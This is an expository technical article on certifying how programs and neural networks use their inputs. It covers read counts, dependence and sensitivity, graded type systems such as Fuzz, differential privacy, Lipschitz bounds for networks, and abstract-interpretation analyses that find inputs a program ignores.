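# Certifying how many times an AI model uses each of its inputs, and how strongly

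## What counts as using an input

A certificate of input usage is a proven statement about how a program uses one of its inputs. The program may be a few lines of code or a trained AI model, and the input may be a number, a word in a prompt or a record in a training set. The statement might be that a credit model ignores an applicant's gender, that a function reads a password exactly once, or that an error of one degree in a temperature reading changes a controller's output by at most half a volt. Much of the theory comes from programming languages, where some compilers reject any program that copies or discards data against the rules. Ordinary neural networks have no such rules, so a certificate must come from analysing the finished network or from building the limit into its design.

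The word "use" has a different sense in each of those examples. The *read count* of an input is the number of places where a computation reads the input or a copy of it. A model *depends* on an input if changing that input alone can change the output for some setting of the others. Otherwise, the input is *redundant*. The *sensitivity* of a model to an input is the largest change in output per unit change in that input, over a stated set of inputs.

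Even one-line programs show that read count, dependence and sensitivity are different things. The expression x − x reads x twice but always gives 0, so it does not depend on x. The expression 10x reads x once and has sensitivity 10. Writing it as a sum of ten x's gives the same function with ten reads. The read count is therefore a property of the program, while dependence and sensitivity are properties of the function it computes. If a program never reads an input or a copy of it, its output cannot depend on that input, though the same information may still arrive through a correlated input.

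Programmers mostly want read counts when the input is a resource. Hanukaev and Eades (2026), in *A Unification of Graded and Substructural Logics*, mention memory leaks, where a program never releases memory it has finished with, and use-after-free errors, where it uses memory it has already released. Both are errors in how often, or when, a program uses a resource.

Dependence claims matter for protecting secrets and for fairness. If the running time of a cryptographic routine depends on the secret key, an attacker can learn about the key by timing the routine. *Quantitative Static Timing Analysis* (2024) describes an analysis that bounds each input's effect on the number of loop iterations, and applies it to a cryptographic library, S2N-BigNum, to certify that this leak is absent. The output in this case is running time, so a usage claim must also specify what counts as output. *Quantitative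 Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) considers a fairness case, namely whether a network's predictions change significantly with the gender field of a record.

*A Semantic Account of Metric Preservation* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for studying sensitivity. Machines that act on the physical world must cope with measurement errors, and differential privacy protects people in a database by bounding how much any one person's presence can influence the answer to a query.

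### The size of an effect

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues call a function r-sensitive if it maps inputs at distance d to outputs at distance at most r·d. The smallest r that works over the whole domain is the function's *Lipschitz constant*. Its value depends on how distance is measured. For example, moving the inputs of a + b from (0, 0) to (1, 1) moves the output by 2. If the distance between two pairs is the sum of the coordinate distances, the inputs also move by 2, and addition has Lipschitz constant 1. If it is the larger of the coordinate distances, the inputs move by only 1, and the constant is 2.

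Change per unit also describes some programs poorly. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds 30,000. If an income is close enough to the threshold, an arbitrarily small change can flip the decision, so no finite number bounds the change per unit. For this reason, *Gradual Sensitivity Typing* (2023), which presents a way to derive sensitivities from a program's text, assigns comparisons infinite sensitivity. It does the same for the product of two variables, because xy changes by y for each unit of x, and y has no upper limit. If y stays between −3 and 3, the sensitivity to x is 3.

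Other measures of size can disagree about which input matters more. *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) uses the example of a toy landing alarm for aircraft, whose inputs are an approach angle of −4 (bad) or 1 (good) and a speed of 1, 2 or 3. At the bad angle, the alarm shows risk level 3 at every speed. At the good angle, it shows 0, 1 or 2 as the speed rises. One measure counts how many different outputs an input can produce while the other input stays fixed. It ranks speed higher, because speed can produce 3 outputs and angle only 2. A second measure takes the gap between the highest and lowest of those outputs, and it ranks angle higher, by 3 to 2. A third measure, change per unit of input, ranks speed higher, because one step of speed can move the risk by 1, while the angle has to move 5 units to shift it by 3, or 0.6 per unit. All these figures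 are correct, but the measures suit different purposes. The gap is useful to someone who worries about a sudden jump in the reported risk, and the count is useful to someone who wants to know how finely an input controls the output.

### A test network

A neural network is a program made almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Its *weights* are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A *layer* is a group of units that receive the same values and pass their results to the next group.

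Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

N(x1, x2, x3) = ReLU(x1 + x3) − ReLU(−x1 − x3) − ReLU(x3) + ReLU(−x3) + 10·x2

It has one layer of four ReLU units, and x2 goes around that layer straight to the output with a weight of 10. To simplify it, note that ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z. If z is positive, the left side is z − 0. If z is negative, it is 0 − (−z), which is again z. With z = x1 + x3, the first two terms of N come to x1 + x3. With z = x3, the next two terms, whose signs are the other way round, come to −x3. The x3's cancel, and

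N(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + 10·x2.

For example, with inputs (2, 1, 5), the output is 7 − 0 − 5 + 0 + 10 = 12. If x3 changes from 5 to −3, the output is 0 − 1 − 0 + 3 + 10 = 12. All four units change value, but the output stays the same.

| Input | Places it enters, before any weighting | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| x3 | 4 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 10 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Counting connections would rank x3 as the most important input, yet it is the only one that could be deleted without changing the output. This network is contrived, and the weights in a trained network will rarely cancel so exactly. But the example shows that we can't infer in general that an input matters a lot because it has many connections, or that it matters little because it has only one.

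### Copying and discarding

The number of times a program uses an input must include uses of its copies. If a program reads x once, stores it as y, and then uses y a thousand times, the correct count is a thousand. Searching the program for the name x would find only one read, and a rule that limited x to a single read would not limit how often the program used its value. Uses of trivially altered copies, such as x + 0, also count. In the test network, the count for x3 is still four under this rule, because the output reads the result of each ReLU unit only once.

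Logicians have also studied how often a proof uses each of its assumptions. Two rules govern this. *Weakening* permits unneeded assumptions, so a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when another is added. *Contraction* lets a proof use the same assumption more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics* classes both as *structural rules*, which apply to propositions of any form.

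Both rules seem harmless when applied to truths, but much less so when applied to money. In a price list from Pientka's *Introduction to Logical Foundations* (2025), tea costs one dollar and coffee costs two. Contraction would let a customer buy coffee by counting a single dollar twice. Weakening would let the customer discard a dollar without using it.

The link to programs comes from a correspondence in which a proof is a program and an assumption is a variable. Under it, as Wadler (1993), in *A taste of linear logic*, explains, a variable can appear more than once only through contraction, and can fail to appear only through weakening. Take both rules away and the result is linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard devised, where a proof uses each assumption exactly once. Keeping only weakening gives "at most once", and keeping only contraction gives "at least once". Type rules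 for programs turn these logics into read counts that a compiler can check. ("Linear" in this sense has nothing to do with straight lines. The function x + x has a straight-line graph, but the expression uses x twice, so it is not linear in the logician's sense.)

A standard neural network can copy or discard values at any layer. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every value, so a layer of 1,000 units reads each of its inputs 1,000 times. A weight of zero drops a value, and a ReLU unit outputs 0 for any negative sum, regardless of its size. Later layers can also cancel what earlier ones read, which is how x3 disappears from the test network. The arithmetic includes no record of how often each input is used, and training can push the weights towards any of these arrangements.

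### The parts of a usage claim

"The model does not use x3" is too vague to prove. A provable claim must specify the unit of input, the quantity, the domain and the tolerance. For the test network, a complete claim would be that for all real values of x1 and x2, changing the feature x3 from any real value to any other changes N by exactly 0.

The quantity is a read count, dependence, or sensitivity with its distances, as defined above. The unit may be a feature (one column of a table), a token (a word or piece of a word that a language model takes in as one item), a whole document, or a training record. If the unit is a training record, the program is the training procedure and its output is the trained model.

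For a given message, a model's output can depend on a phrase even if it doesn't depend on any single token in it. Suppose a filter flags a message if either of two tokens is a forbidden word, and a particular message contains the word in both places. Changing either token alone doesn't affect the output, but replacing both with allowed words does. This problem comes from certifying a single prediction. If no single-token change affects the output for any message, then changing several tokens can't affect it either, because they can be replaced one at a time.

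The domain is the set of inputs that the claim covers. It can be the input for a single prediction, a region around that input, or everything the model could receive. The function ReLU(x − 5), for example, does not depend on x when x is between 0 and 5, but has sensitivity 1 to x above 5. A certificate that x is unused is correct for the region from 0 to 5, but it does not cover an input of 7.

Tolerance is the largest change in the output that still counts as no change. If the third term of the test network is changed from −ReLU(x3) to −0.99·ReLU(x3), the network computes x1 + 10·x2 + 0.01·x3 for positive x3. It is then false that the output doesn't depend on x3 at all, but true that x3 changes the output by at most 0.01 per unit, which is probably good enough for most purposes. Even in the original network, rounding can make the output depend on x3 when x3 is large enough. In standard 64-bit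 arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 gives 10^16, so with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 10^16, a computer that evaluates the formula from left to right gets 0 instead of 1. An accurate certificate would therefore either limit the size of x3 or allow for rounding error.

### Soundness, and how a certificate differs from an estimate

A usage claim becomes a certificate when a proof or a sound computation establishes it for every input in the stated domain. A method is *sound* if it may overstate usage but never understates it. In the notation of Mazzucato and colleagues, if the true impact of an input is k and the analysis reports k′, then k ≤ k′. Similarly, for read counts, Hanukaev and Eades note that most systems that attach usage labels to variables only require the label to be an upper bound on actual use.

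A sound method can still give unhelpful results. In the test network, reporting a sensitivity of at most 4 for x3 would be sound, although the true sensitivity is 0. Reporting at most 9 for x2 would be unsound. An analysis that checks only which names occur in x − x will report that the result may depend on x, which is sound but imprecise. Even a method that always reported that the model may use every input by any amount would be sound, so in practice methods are compared by how close k′ comes to k and how much computation they need.

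A result of "may depend" from a sound method therefore doesn't prove dependence. Two examples are enough to prove dependence. N(0, 0, 0) is 0 and N(0, 1, 0) is 10, so N depends on x2. Proving that an input has no effect is much harder, because it means showing that no such pair exists.

That is why tests alone cannot certify that an input is unused unless they cover the whole domain. If a model reacts to an input in only one case out of a million, ten thousand random tests will miss the reaction about 99% of the time. Mazzucato and colleagues raise this kind of objection to an earlier method by Barowy and colleagues, which uses a stochastic procedure to estimate the impact of spreadsheet cells. They argue that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical work because it lacks mathematical guarantees.

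However, an estimate can also come with guarantees. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* aims to estimate how many inputs have a given property, with proven limits on the error, and treats this as a fundamentally different task from checking whether any such input exists. A rigorous finding that gender changes a lending model's decision for roughly one applicant in a million would be good evidence that the effect is rare, but it would also refute the claim that the model ignores gender.

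## Counting uses with type rules

A type system is a set of rules that a compiler applies to a program's text before the program runs. In most languages, a type specifies only the kind of value, such as a number or a list. Some type systems also label each input with a limit on how the program may use it. A program that passes the compiler's check stays within these limits whatever values its inputs take, so the check proves the usage claim without test runs.

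### From "exactly once" to a number

Girard's linear logic (1987) allows exceptions to the exactly-once rule. A proof can use a marked assumption, written !A, any number of times or not at all. In 1992, Girard, Scedrov and Scott introduced bounded linear logic, where the mark carries a limit, so a proof may use !ₙA at most n times. *Same Coeffect, Different Base* (Liepelt, Marshall and Orchard, 2026) traces how these limits reached current programming languages. Its example is a program that takes a function and applies it twice in a row. In bounded linear logic, the program's type can state that it needs two uses of that function.

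In 2014, two groups independently replaced the whole numbers with more general labels. The rules need only a way to add labels, a way to multiply them, a 0, a 1 and an ordering. One version has two labels, for low and high security. A function that takes a high-security input and returns a low-security output can pass the check only if it doesn't use the input. The same rules that count reads can therefore certify that an output doesn't depend on an input.

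Several languages now check labels of this kind. Quantitative type theory, which McBride proposed in 2016 and Atkey refined in 2018, is the basis of Idris 2. Its usual labels are 0, 1 and ω, where ω means any number of uses. Because 1 + 1 = ω, a function that reads its argument twice gets the same label as one that reads it a thousand times. Linear Haskell, an extension of the main Haskell compiler, also separates arguments that a function must use exactly once from all the others. Both languages can certify "exactly once", but these labels can't express "at most five times". Granule, a research language, can express that limit because it also accepts whole numbers as labels.

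The languages also differ in where they put the labels. Some start from linear logic and add a special type for anything a program may reuse, while others label every input. Liepelt and colleagues proved that simple versions of the two styles translate into each other, preserving types, labels and behaviour. When they added pairs and alternatives to both, one direction of the translation failed, and they had to extend the linear style to repair it. For plain read counts, then, the choice of style makes little difference to what a programmer can certify.

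### Typing a short program

Four rules are enough to count uses in a small program:

- Variable: the expression x uses x once and every other input zero times.
- Application: if f uses its argument r times, then f(a) uses each input as often as f does, plus r times as often as a does.
- Contraction: if two parts of an expression use the same input r times and s times, the whole expression uses it r + s times.
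- Weakening: an input that doesn't appear gets the label 0.

In symbols, if Γ is the list of labels for f and Δ is the list for a, the list for f(a) is Γ + r·Δ.

Take the program p, which calls a helper function named double:

double(y) = y + y

p(x) = double(double(x)) + x

The compiler works from the inside outwards:

1. By the variable rule, each y in double has the label 1.
2. Addition uses each of its arguments once, so by contraction y + y has the label 1 + 1 = 2. The compiler records that double uses its argument 2 times.
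3. In p, the innermost x has the label 1, so by the application rule double(x) uses x 2·1 = 2 times.
4. The outer call multiplies by 2 again, so double(double(x)) uses x 4 times.
5. The final "+ x" adds one more use, which makes 5.

Writing p out in full gives (x + x) + (x + x) + x, which contains five x's. A compiler with a limit of four would reject the program.

The compiler works out the label for double once and reuses it at every call, so it never has to write the program out in full. Twenty nested calls to double read x 1,048,576 times, but the compiler gets that figure from twenty multiplications. The main practical advantage of type rules is that the work of checking grows with the length of the program's text rather than the number of steps the program takes to run.

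### From a count to a sensitivity

A read count does not limit the size of an input's effect. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) keeps the arithmetic of the labels but changes what they mean. In its language, later named Fuzz, every type has a distance between its values. The distance between two numbers is their ordinary difference, and the distance between two sets is the number of elements in exactly one of the two. A label r on an argument means that the function is r-sensitive in that argument.

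Labels add when a program reuses a variable, even if the program never multiplies that variable by anything. For example, a function might turn x into the pair (x, x). If the distance between pairs is the sum of the distances between their parts, moving x by 1 moves the pair by 2. Labels multiply when one function feeds another. If g is 2-sensitive and f is 3-sensitive, moving x by 1 moves g(x) by at most 2 and f(g(x)) by at most 6.

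Fuzz labels need not be whole numbers. The function x/2 has the label 1/2, and 10x has the label 10, so a Fuzz label equals the read count only when every operation passes changes on without shrinking or enlarging them. A label of ∞ places no limit on how much a change in the input can affect the output.

Fuzz also has a second kind of pair, whose distance is the larger of the two changes instead of their sum. Copying x into both parts of such a pair keeps the label at 1, because both parts change by the same amount when x does. The program can then take out either part, but not both.

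Sorting a list of numbers is 1-sensitive because when one value overtakes another, the two are equal, so swapping them doesn't change the output. But sorting normally relies on comparisons, which Fuzz labels ∞ because their sensitivity is infinite. Reed and Pierce added a built-in operation that puts two numbers in order and has the label 1. A sorting program built from that operation passes the check with the label 1 too. The tightness of a label can therefore depend heavily on which built-in operations the language offers.

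### Why the labels are correct

Reed and Pierce call their soundness theorem *metric preservation*. Suppose a program passes the check with labels r1, …, rn on its inputs. If each input xi moves by a distance si, the output moves by at most

r1·s1 + r2·s2 + … + rn·sn.

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues give a short proof for programs without recursion. Each typing rule matches a simple fact about distances. An expression that is just a variable changes by exactly as much as the variable's value. A sum a + b changes by at most the change in a plus the change in b. Copying an input splits its allowance of r + s into r for one copy and s for the other. Feeding an s-sensitive result into an r-sensitive function gives a sensitivity of at most r·s. A program consists of such steps, so if the label on every step is correct, the label on the whole program is too.

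Recursion makes the proof harder and can also weaken the labels. The original rule multiplies the label of every outside variable in a recursive definition by ∞. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues show that this multiplier is often larger than necessary. If each round depends on the previous one with a label r below 1, the multiplier is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). With r = 1/2, it is 2 instead of ∞.

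A label of 0 does not always guarantee that an input has no effect. In Fuzz, true and false are infinitely far apart, so a label of 0 on a yes-or-no input limits the change in the output to 0·∞. The original Fuzz work set this product to 0. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues set it to ∞, because otherwise multiplying all distances by 0 would reduce the distance between true and false to 0, and the rule for branching would no longer be valid at the label 0.

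Under their convention, the theorem gives no guarantee when a yes-or-no input with the label 0 flips, and a program could branch on that input and return different answers. Any change to a numeric input is finite, so a label of 0 proves that the output stays the same. Entering a yes-or-no field as the number 0 or 1 is therefore a safer way to certify that a model ignores it.

### Typing the test network

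The test network uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication by a fixed number and ReLU. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, which is on Reed and Pierce's list of 1-sensitive functions. The language has to supply ReLU as a built-in operation with the label 1, because the comparison in "if z > 0 then z, else 0" would give it the label ∞, as in sorting.

The labels for each term, and for the whole network, are as follows.

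| Expression | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x1 − x3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10·x2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| N (sum of the labels above) | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| True sensitivity | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The labels for x1 and x3 equal their read counts, because every weight on their paths is 1 or −1. The label for x2 includes its weight of 10, so Fuzz correctly ranks x2 first. All three labels are sound, but only the one for x2 is exact. If x3 changes from 5 to −3, a distance of 8, the theorem allows the output to change by up to 4·8 = 32, but the output stays the same.

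The gap has two causes. First, the rules don't record which units are active together. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) are never both positive, so at any point a small change in z passes through only one of them. The rules count both, so x1 gets 2 instead of 1.

The second reason is that labels have no sign. Reed and Pierce give x + y and x − y the same type, so x + x and x − x both get the label 2. That label is exact for x + x but too high for x − x, which is always 0. A rule that works only from the labels of the two parts can't distinguish these expressions, so to be sound it must give both a label of at least 2.

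Keeping the signs would lower the bound only from 4 to 2. When x3 rises by 1, the first two terms of N can each raise the output by up to 1, and the next two can each lower it by up to 1, so the net change is between −2 and 2. To reach 0, a method must also determine which units are active at the same time, as some of the tighter numerical methods do.

Another option is to simplify the program first. The simplified formula x1 + 10·x2 gets the exact labels 1, 10 and 0. But someone has to find that formula and prove it equivalent to the original program, and that proof already contains the difficult part of the certificate. Finding and proving the formula was easy for the test network only because its terms obviously cancel.

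### Differential privacy

Reed and Pierce designed Fuzz for *differential privacy*, which limits what the answer to a query can reveal about any one person in a database. The query adds random noise to its answer, so the same database can produce different answers on different occasions. A randomised query q is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases b and b′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

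Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[q(b′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Reed and Pierce give the example of a patient who worries that the answer to a query might lead an insurer to refuse her. With ε = 0.1, including her record can multiply the chance of a refusal by at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. A 5% chance without her record would rise to at most about 5.5% with it.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the query. Adding or removing one patient changes the number of patients over 40 by at most 1, so this count has sensitivity 1. The standard method for a c-sensitive query adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with its spread set to c/ε. With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the spread is 10, which hardly matters in a count of several thousand. If the programmer underestimates c, the noise is too small and the privacy claim is false, but the program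 still runs and its answers look normal. A proven bound on c is therefore more useful than a plausible estimate.

Fuzz handles privacy with the same rules as sensitivity, using a particular distance between probability distributions. This distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for the same outcome, divided by ε. Under this distance, a function from databases to distributions is 1-sensitive exactly when it is an ε-differentially private query, and a label of k on the database means the query is kε-differentially private.

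The bound for repeated use comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose k queries read the same database, each with its own noise and a privacy loss of at most ε. The probability of a particular series of answers is the product of k probabilities, one for each query. Adding or removing a record changes each of these by at most a factor of e^ε, so it changes the product by at most a factor of (e^ε)^k = e^(kε). The total privacy loss from k uses of a record is therefore at most kε. This also holds if later queries depend on earlier answers, because each probability is then conditional on the answers before it.

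The total privacy loss can be lower than kε. If two queries read separate groups of records, each person's data affects only one of them, so the total is still ε. Once a noisy answer is public, anyone can reuse it as often as they like without further privacy loss, so Fuzz labels it ∞.

Reed and Pierce apply these rules to k-means, a method that sorts data points into k clusters. For every cluster, each round of their program computes noisy versions of the sum of the first coordinates, the sum of the second coordinates and the number of points. The privacy loss is therefore 3ε for one round and 6ε for two. Extra clusters don't increase it, because each point belongs to only one cluster. In three test runs with two clusters, 12,500 artificial data points and a total privacy loss of 0.05, the program usually came reasonably close to the true centres.

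### What later systems add

Fuzz labels are fixed numbers. One round of k-means has the label 3, and two rounds, written as a separate function, have the label 6. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* (Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues) introduces DFuzz, an extension of Fuzz whose labels can contain variables. A single function for n rounds can then have the label 3n, even if n isn't known until run time. *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2018) extends Fuzz to (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a looser form of privacy that adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

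Fuzz can measure the combined change in several inputs as the sum of the changes or as the largest one. Bunched Fuzz extends this to the family of Lp distances, which includes those two and ordinary straight-line distance. It lets a programmer group inputs and choose a distance for each group. The choice can greatly change the bound on the output. If 100 inputs each change by 0.1, their combined change is 10 as a sum, 1 as a straight-line distance and 0.1 as the largest change. A sensitivity of 2 then allows the output to change by up to 20, 2 or 0.2.

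All these systems treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (Kellison, 2025) presents NumFuzz, in which the type of a result includes a limit on its rounding error. The limit depends on sensitivity because a later step can magnify an earlier error. If one step produces an error of up to u, and the next is s-sensitive and adds an error of up to v, the total error is at most s·u + v.

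In one of Kellison's examples, a function needs a routine that computes powers of 2 with a relative error of at most 2.17 × 10⁻¹⁹. If a programmer supplies a routine whose type allows an error of 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶, the compiler rejects the program. She reports that the NumFuzz prototype finds bounds about as good as those of existing tools, often much faster. Many automated tools for this task struggle with programs of more than a few hundred arithmetic operations, and even a small neural network performs far more than that.

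*Forte* (Abuah, 2026) brings sensitivity labels to Rust, a language in which programs often overwrite values in memory. Overwriting is risky because, if two names refer to the same place in memory, a change through one name makes the label on the other out of date. Rust's compiler guarantees that while a function has permission to overwrite a value, nothing else can reach it, and Abuah's soundness proof relies on this guarantee. Forte doesn't restrict copying, and a second read of a value adds to its label.

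Abuah tested Forte on routines modelled on OpenDP, a widely used privacy library. The library contains 68 hand-written sensitivity formulas for its data transformations, and only 14 of them have written proofs. One common task is to limit each number to a fixed range and then add up the results. If ages can range from 0 to 100, replacing one person's record can change the sum by 100, so the sum has sensitivity 100. A programmer might assume the sum is 1-sensitive because limiting a number is, and would then add noise that is 100 times too small. Forte rejects the label 1 for this program and accepts the width of the range.

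Since counts, sensitivities and security levels follow similar rules, a single language might cover them all. Bernardy and Abel (2026), in *Arbitrary Functors as Modalities in a Linear Calculus*, design one by treating each label as an operation on types. In the version for sensitivity, the label p multiplies all distances by p. In another version, the label p turns a type into an array of p values. A general theorem about the language shows that the sensitivity labels are sound, so the sensitivity version doesn't need its own long proof.

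Their language also allows labels that break the usual law p(q + r) = pq + pr, as some side effects of programs do, but this makes the syntax much more complicated. Bernardy and Abel checked their results by computer, which is valuable because a mistake in a small convention, such as the value of 0·∞, can go unnoticed.

### What a trained network would need

To type a trained network, the checker needs a finite label for every operation. Multiplying by a fixed weight w has the label |w|, and ReLU has the label 1. For a network made only of these parts, the checker can replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output, and add up the products for that input. In the test network, x3 reaches the output by four paths, each with a product of 1, so its total is 4. If the checker works layer by layer, this takes about as much arithmetic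 as running the network once, so a network's size alone doesn't make it impractical to check.

Some common operations have no finite label. Attention layers, which let a language model combine information from different tokens, multiply numbers that both depend on the input. As with xy, the sensitivity of these products is infinite unless the values stay within a fixed range. A designer could impose a range, but this changes the model unless the values already stay within it. A classifier's last step, which picks the class with the highest score, jumps from one answer to another, so a useful label would have to apply to the scores instead of the chosen class.

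Even when the labels are finite, they can be so large for a deep network that the certificate, though sound, excludes almost nothing. Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 units, each unit reads every output of the layer before, and every weight has size 0.03. Each layer multiplies the labels by 1,000 · 0.03 = 30. After ten layers, the label on each input, for the sum of the changes in all 1,000 outputs, is 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. If the weights have random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the effect of a typical change is many orders of magnitude smaller.

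Designers can avoid this growth by choosing layers that keep their sensitivity low. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on layers with built-in bounds. If every layer has a sensitivity of at most 1, measured with the same distance, the product stays at 1 or below for any number of layers. Designers must choose these layers before training, so this doesn't help someone who already has an ordinary network.

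The proof must also apply to the arithmetic the computer performs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes counterexamples to certificates from a tool whose correctness proof assumed exact numbers. An attacker who controls the weights can make that tool issue false certificates for ordinary test images. With rounding, a network no longer has a Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, so the paper's method keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate limit on the rounding error. NumFuzz uses types to make a similar separation, but Kellison developed it for numerical programs, not trained networks.

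We have found no example of anyone using a type system like Fuzz to certify a trained network of useful size, although one may exist. The most similar tools are numerical ones that apply the same rule for composition. For example, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program that finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change and multiplies these factors together, with a formal proof that the procedure is correct. The program produces one bound for the whole input, whereas Fuzz would give each input its own label. This matters for finding out which inputs a model uses, because a single bound for the test network would have to be at least 10 and would not show that x3 has no effect.

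## Checking the program code around a model

A certificate for a trained network covers only the numbers that reach the network. Before that, ordinary code loads, filters, joins and rescales the data, and an input can disappear or gain too much weight. *Static Analysis for Data Science* (Urban, 2024) gives the example of nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases that went missing from England's official figures in 2020. News reports blamed Excel, which cut off the rows of a laboratory file that exceeded its limit. Analysing a model trained on those figures would not have revealed the error, since the missing rows never reached it.

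Most of this code is in languages such as Python, whose types don't limit how often a program uses its data. The methods in this section therefore analyse the program as its author wrote it.

### Running a program on sets of values

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as intervals, instead of on single values. Suppose a program reads an age between 0 and 120, subtracts 18, and replaces any negative result with 0. The result lies between −18 and 102 after the subtraction, and between 0 and 102 after the replacement. These two steps cover every possible age. The method is sound because the interval at each step must include every value that a real run could produce there, so the last interval includes every real result.

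The analysis can also be imprecise. If x lies between 0 and 10, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −10 and 10, because the intervals don't record that both x's have the same value. Loops cause a further loss of precision. A counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 gives the intervals 0 to 0, 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on, and the analysis might never finish. To prevent this, the analyser jumps to a larger set, such as "0 or more" (a step called *widening*), and checks that another round of the loop stays inside it.

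An analysis can also run backwards. It starts with a set of outputs, or with the variables that matter at the end of the program, and works out line by line what could have led to them.

### What makes an input unused

In 2018, Urban and Müller, in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, applied this method to find inputs that a program ignores. By their definition, an input i is unused if, for every run of the program and every other value v of i, there is a run that

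- starts with i = v,
- starts with the same values for all the other inputs, and
- has the same outcome.

If a program makes no random choices, this is the same as i being redundant. The outcome is either the program's final output or that it never stops, so an input counts as used even if it only determines whether the program stops.

The definition is weaker for programs that make random choices, because it considers which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Suppose a hiring program randomly rejects 1% of men and 99% of women. Both outcomes are possible for everyone, so gender counts as unused. A claim about a randomised program needs a measure that includes probabilities, as differential privacy does.

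The definition also causes a technical problem, because abstract interpretation usually considers some runs that can't happen, and these extra runs can hide a dependence. They are harmless for a claim such as "the output never exceeds 102", because if the claim holds for the larger set of runs, it holds for the real ones. For an example of a hidden dependence, suppose students who pass maths always pass overall, while students who fail maths may pass or fail overall. The overall result depends on maths. If the analysis wrongly adds a run in which a student passes maths and fails overall, both overall results seem possible whether or not the student passes maths, so maths looks unused.

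Urban and Müller avoid this by grouping runs by outcome and checking which input values can lead to each one. They use this to derive analyses that overestimate the set of inputs that may matter, so any input outside that set is certain to be unused.

### A short program with two mistakes

One of Urban and Müller's examples is a program meant to check whether a student has passed English, maths and science. A bonus can make up for failing maths or science. Each of the four inputs is either true or false.

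```
1  passing = True
2  if not english: english = False    # should set passing
3  if not math: passing = bonus
4  if not math: passing = bonus       # should test science
```

The program runs without errors, but the mistakes in lines 2 and 4 mean that it ignores the marks in English and science. The analysis finds this by working backwards with a list of the variables whose current values may affect the result:

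1. At the end, the list contains only passing.
2. Line 4 may copy bonus into passing, so bonus joins the list. The value of math decides whether this happens, so math joins too. If math is true, passing keeps its earlier value, so passing stays on the list.
3. Line 3 is the same as line 4 and adds nothing.
4. Line 2 tests english, but the only variable it can change is english itself, which isn't on the list. English therefore stays off it.
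5. Line 1 sets passing to True whatever its earlier value, so passing leaves the list.

Only math and bonus remain, so english and science are unused.

The program uses `math` only to decide whether an assignment happens, and never copies it into `passing`. To catch such cases, the analysis adds the variables in a condition to the list if the code under that condition changes a listed variable or uses another variable. Because conditions can be nested, the analysis keeps a separate record for each level. Each record marks a variable as used, used only outside the current block, overwritten in the current block, or not used.

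The same method can find unused parts of a list. Another of Urban and Müller's programs counts the grades below 4 and passes a student if fewer than half are that low. Its loop mistakenly starts at the second grade. With grades of 2, 3, 5 and 6, the student should fail because two of the four are below 4, but the program counts only one and passes the student. The analysis divides the list into segments, marks each one separately, and correctly reports that the program never uses the first grade.

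Urban and Müller's prototype, Lyra, accepts a limited subset of Python, and they demonstrate the analysis only on small examples. Ferreira later built a version for Facebook Infer, an analyser for Java, C, C++ and Objective-C, and reports that it finds input usage errors in a benchmark from related work.

The analysis checks where variables appear and doesn't simplify arithmetic, so it would count x3 as used in the test network. It is suitable for finding data that a program drops or leaves unused, but not for showing that a trained network ignores an input. Members of the same research group later developed a separate analysis for networks.

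### Two older analyses as special cases

Urban and Müller show that two existing kinds of analysis can also find unused inputs. Each keeps only part of the information about which starting values lead to which outcomes.

Information-flow analysis checks that secret values can't influence public results. If all the inputs are marked secret and the output public, a program that passes the check uses none of its inputs. The school program fails at line 3, where math and bonus start to influence passing. This failure shows only that at least one input may matter. To find out which, the analysis must be run once per input, with only that input marked secret. Urban and Müller consider this too cumbersome for programs that read a lot of data.

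Compilers use live-variable analysis to find values that a program may still need. Urban and Müller use a stricter version, in which a variable is live if the program uses it to compute another live variable, or if it appears in any statement other than an assignment. Line 2 tests english, so english counts as live even though the test has no effect.

This crude treatment of conditions is an advantage when a program might never stop. The loop "while not english: english = False" runs forever if english is false, so english affects the outcome even if the value of passing never changes. Live-variable analysis counts english as used because it appears in the loop's condition, but the other two analyses miss it.

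| Analysis | Inputs it reports as unused in the school program | Sound if the program may never stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow, all inputs secret | none | no |
| Strict live variables | science | yes |
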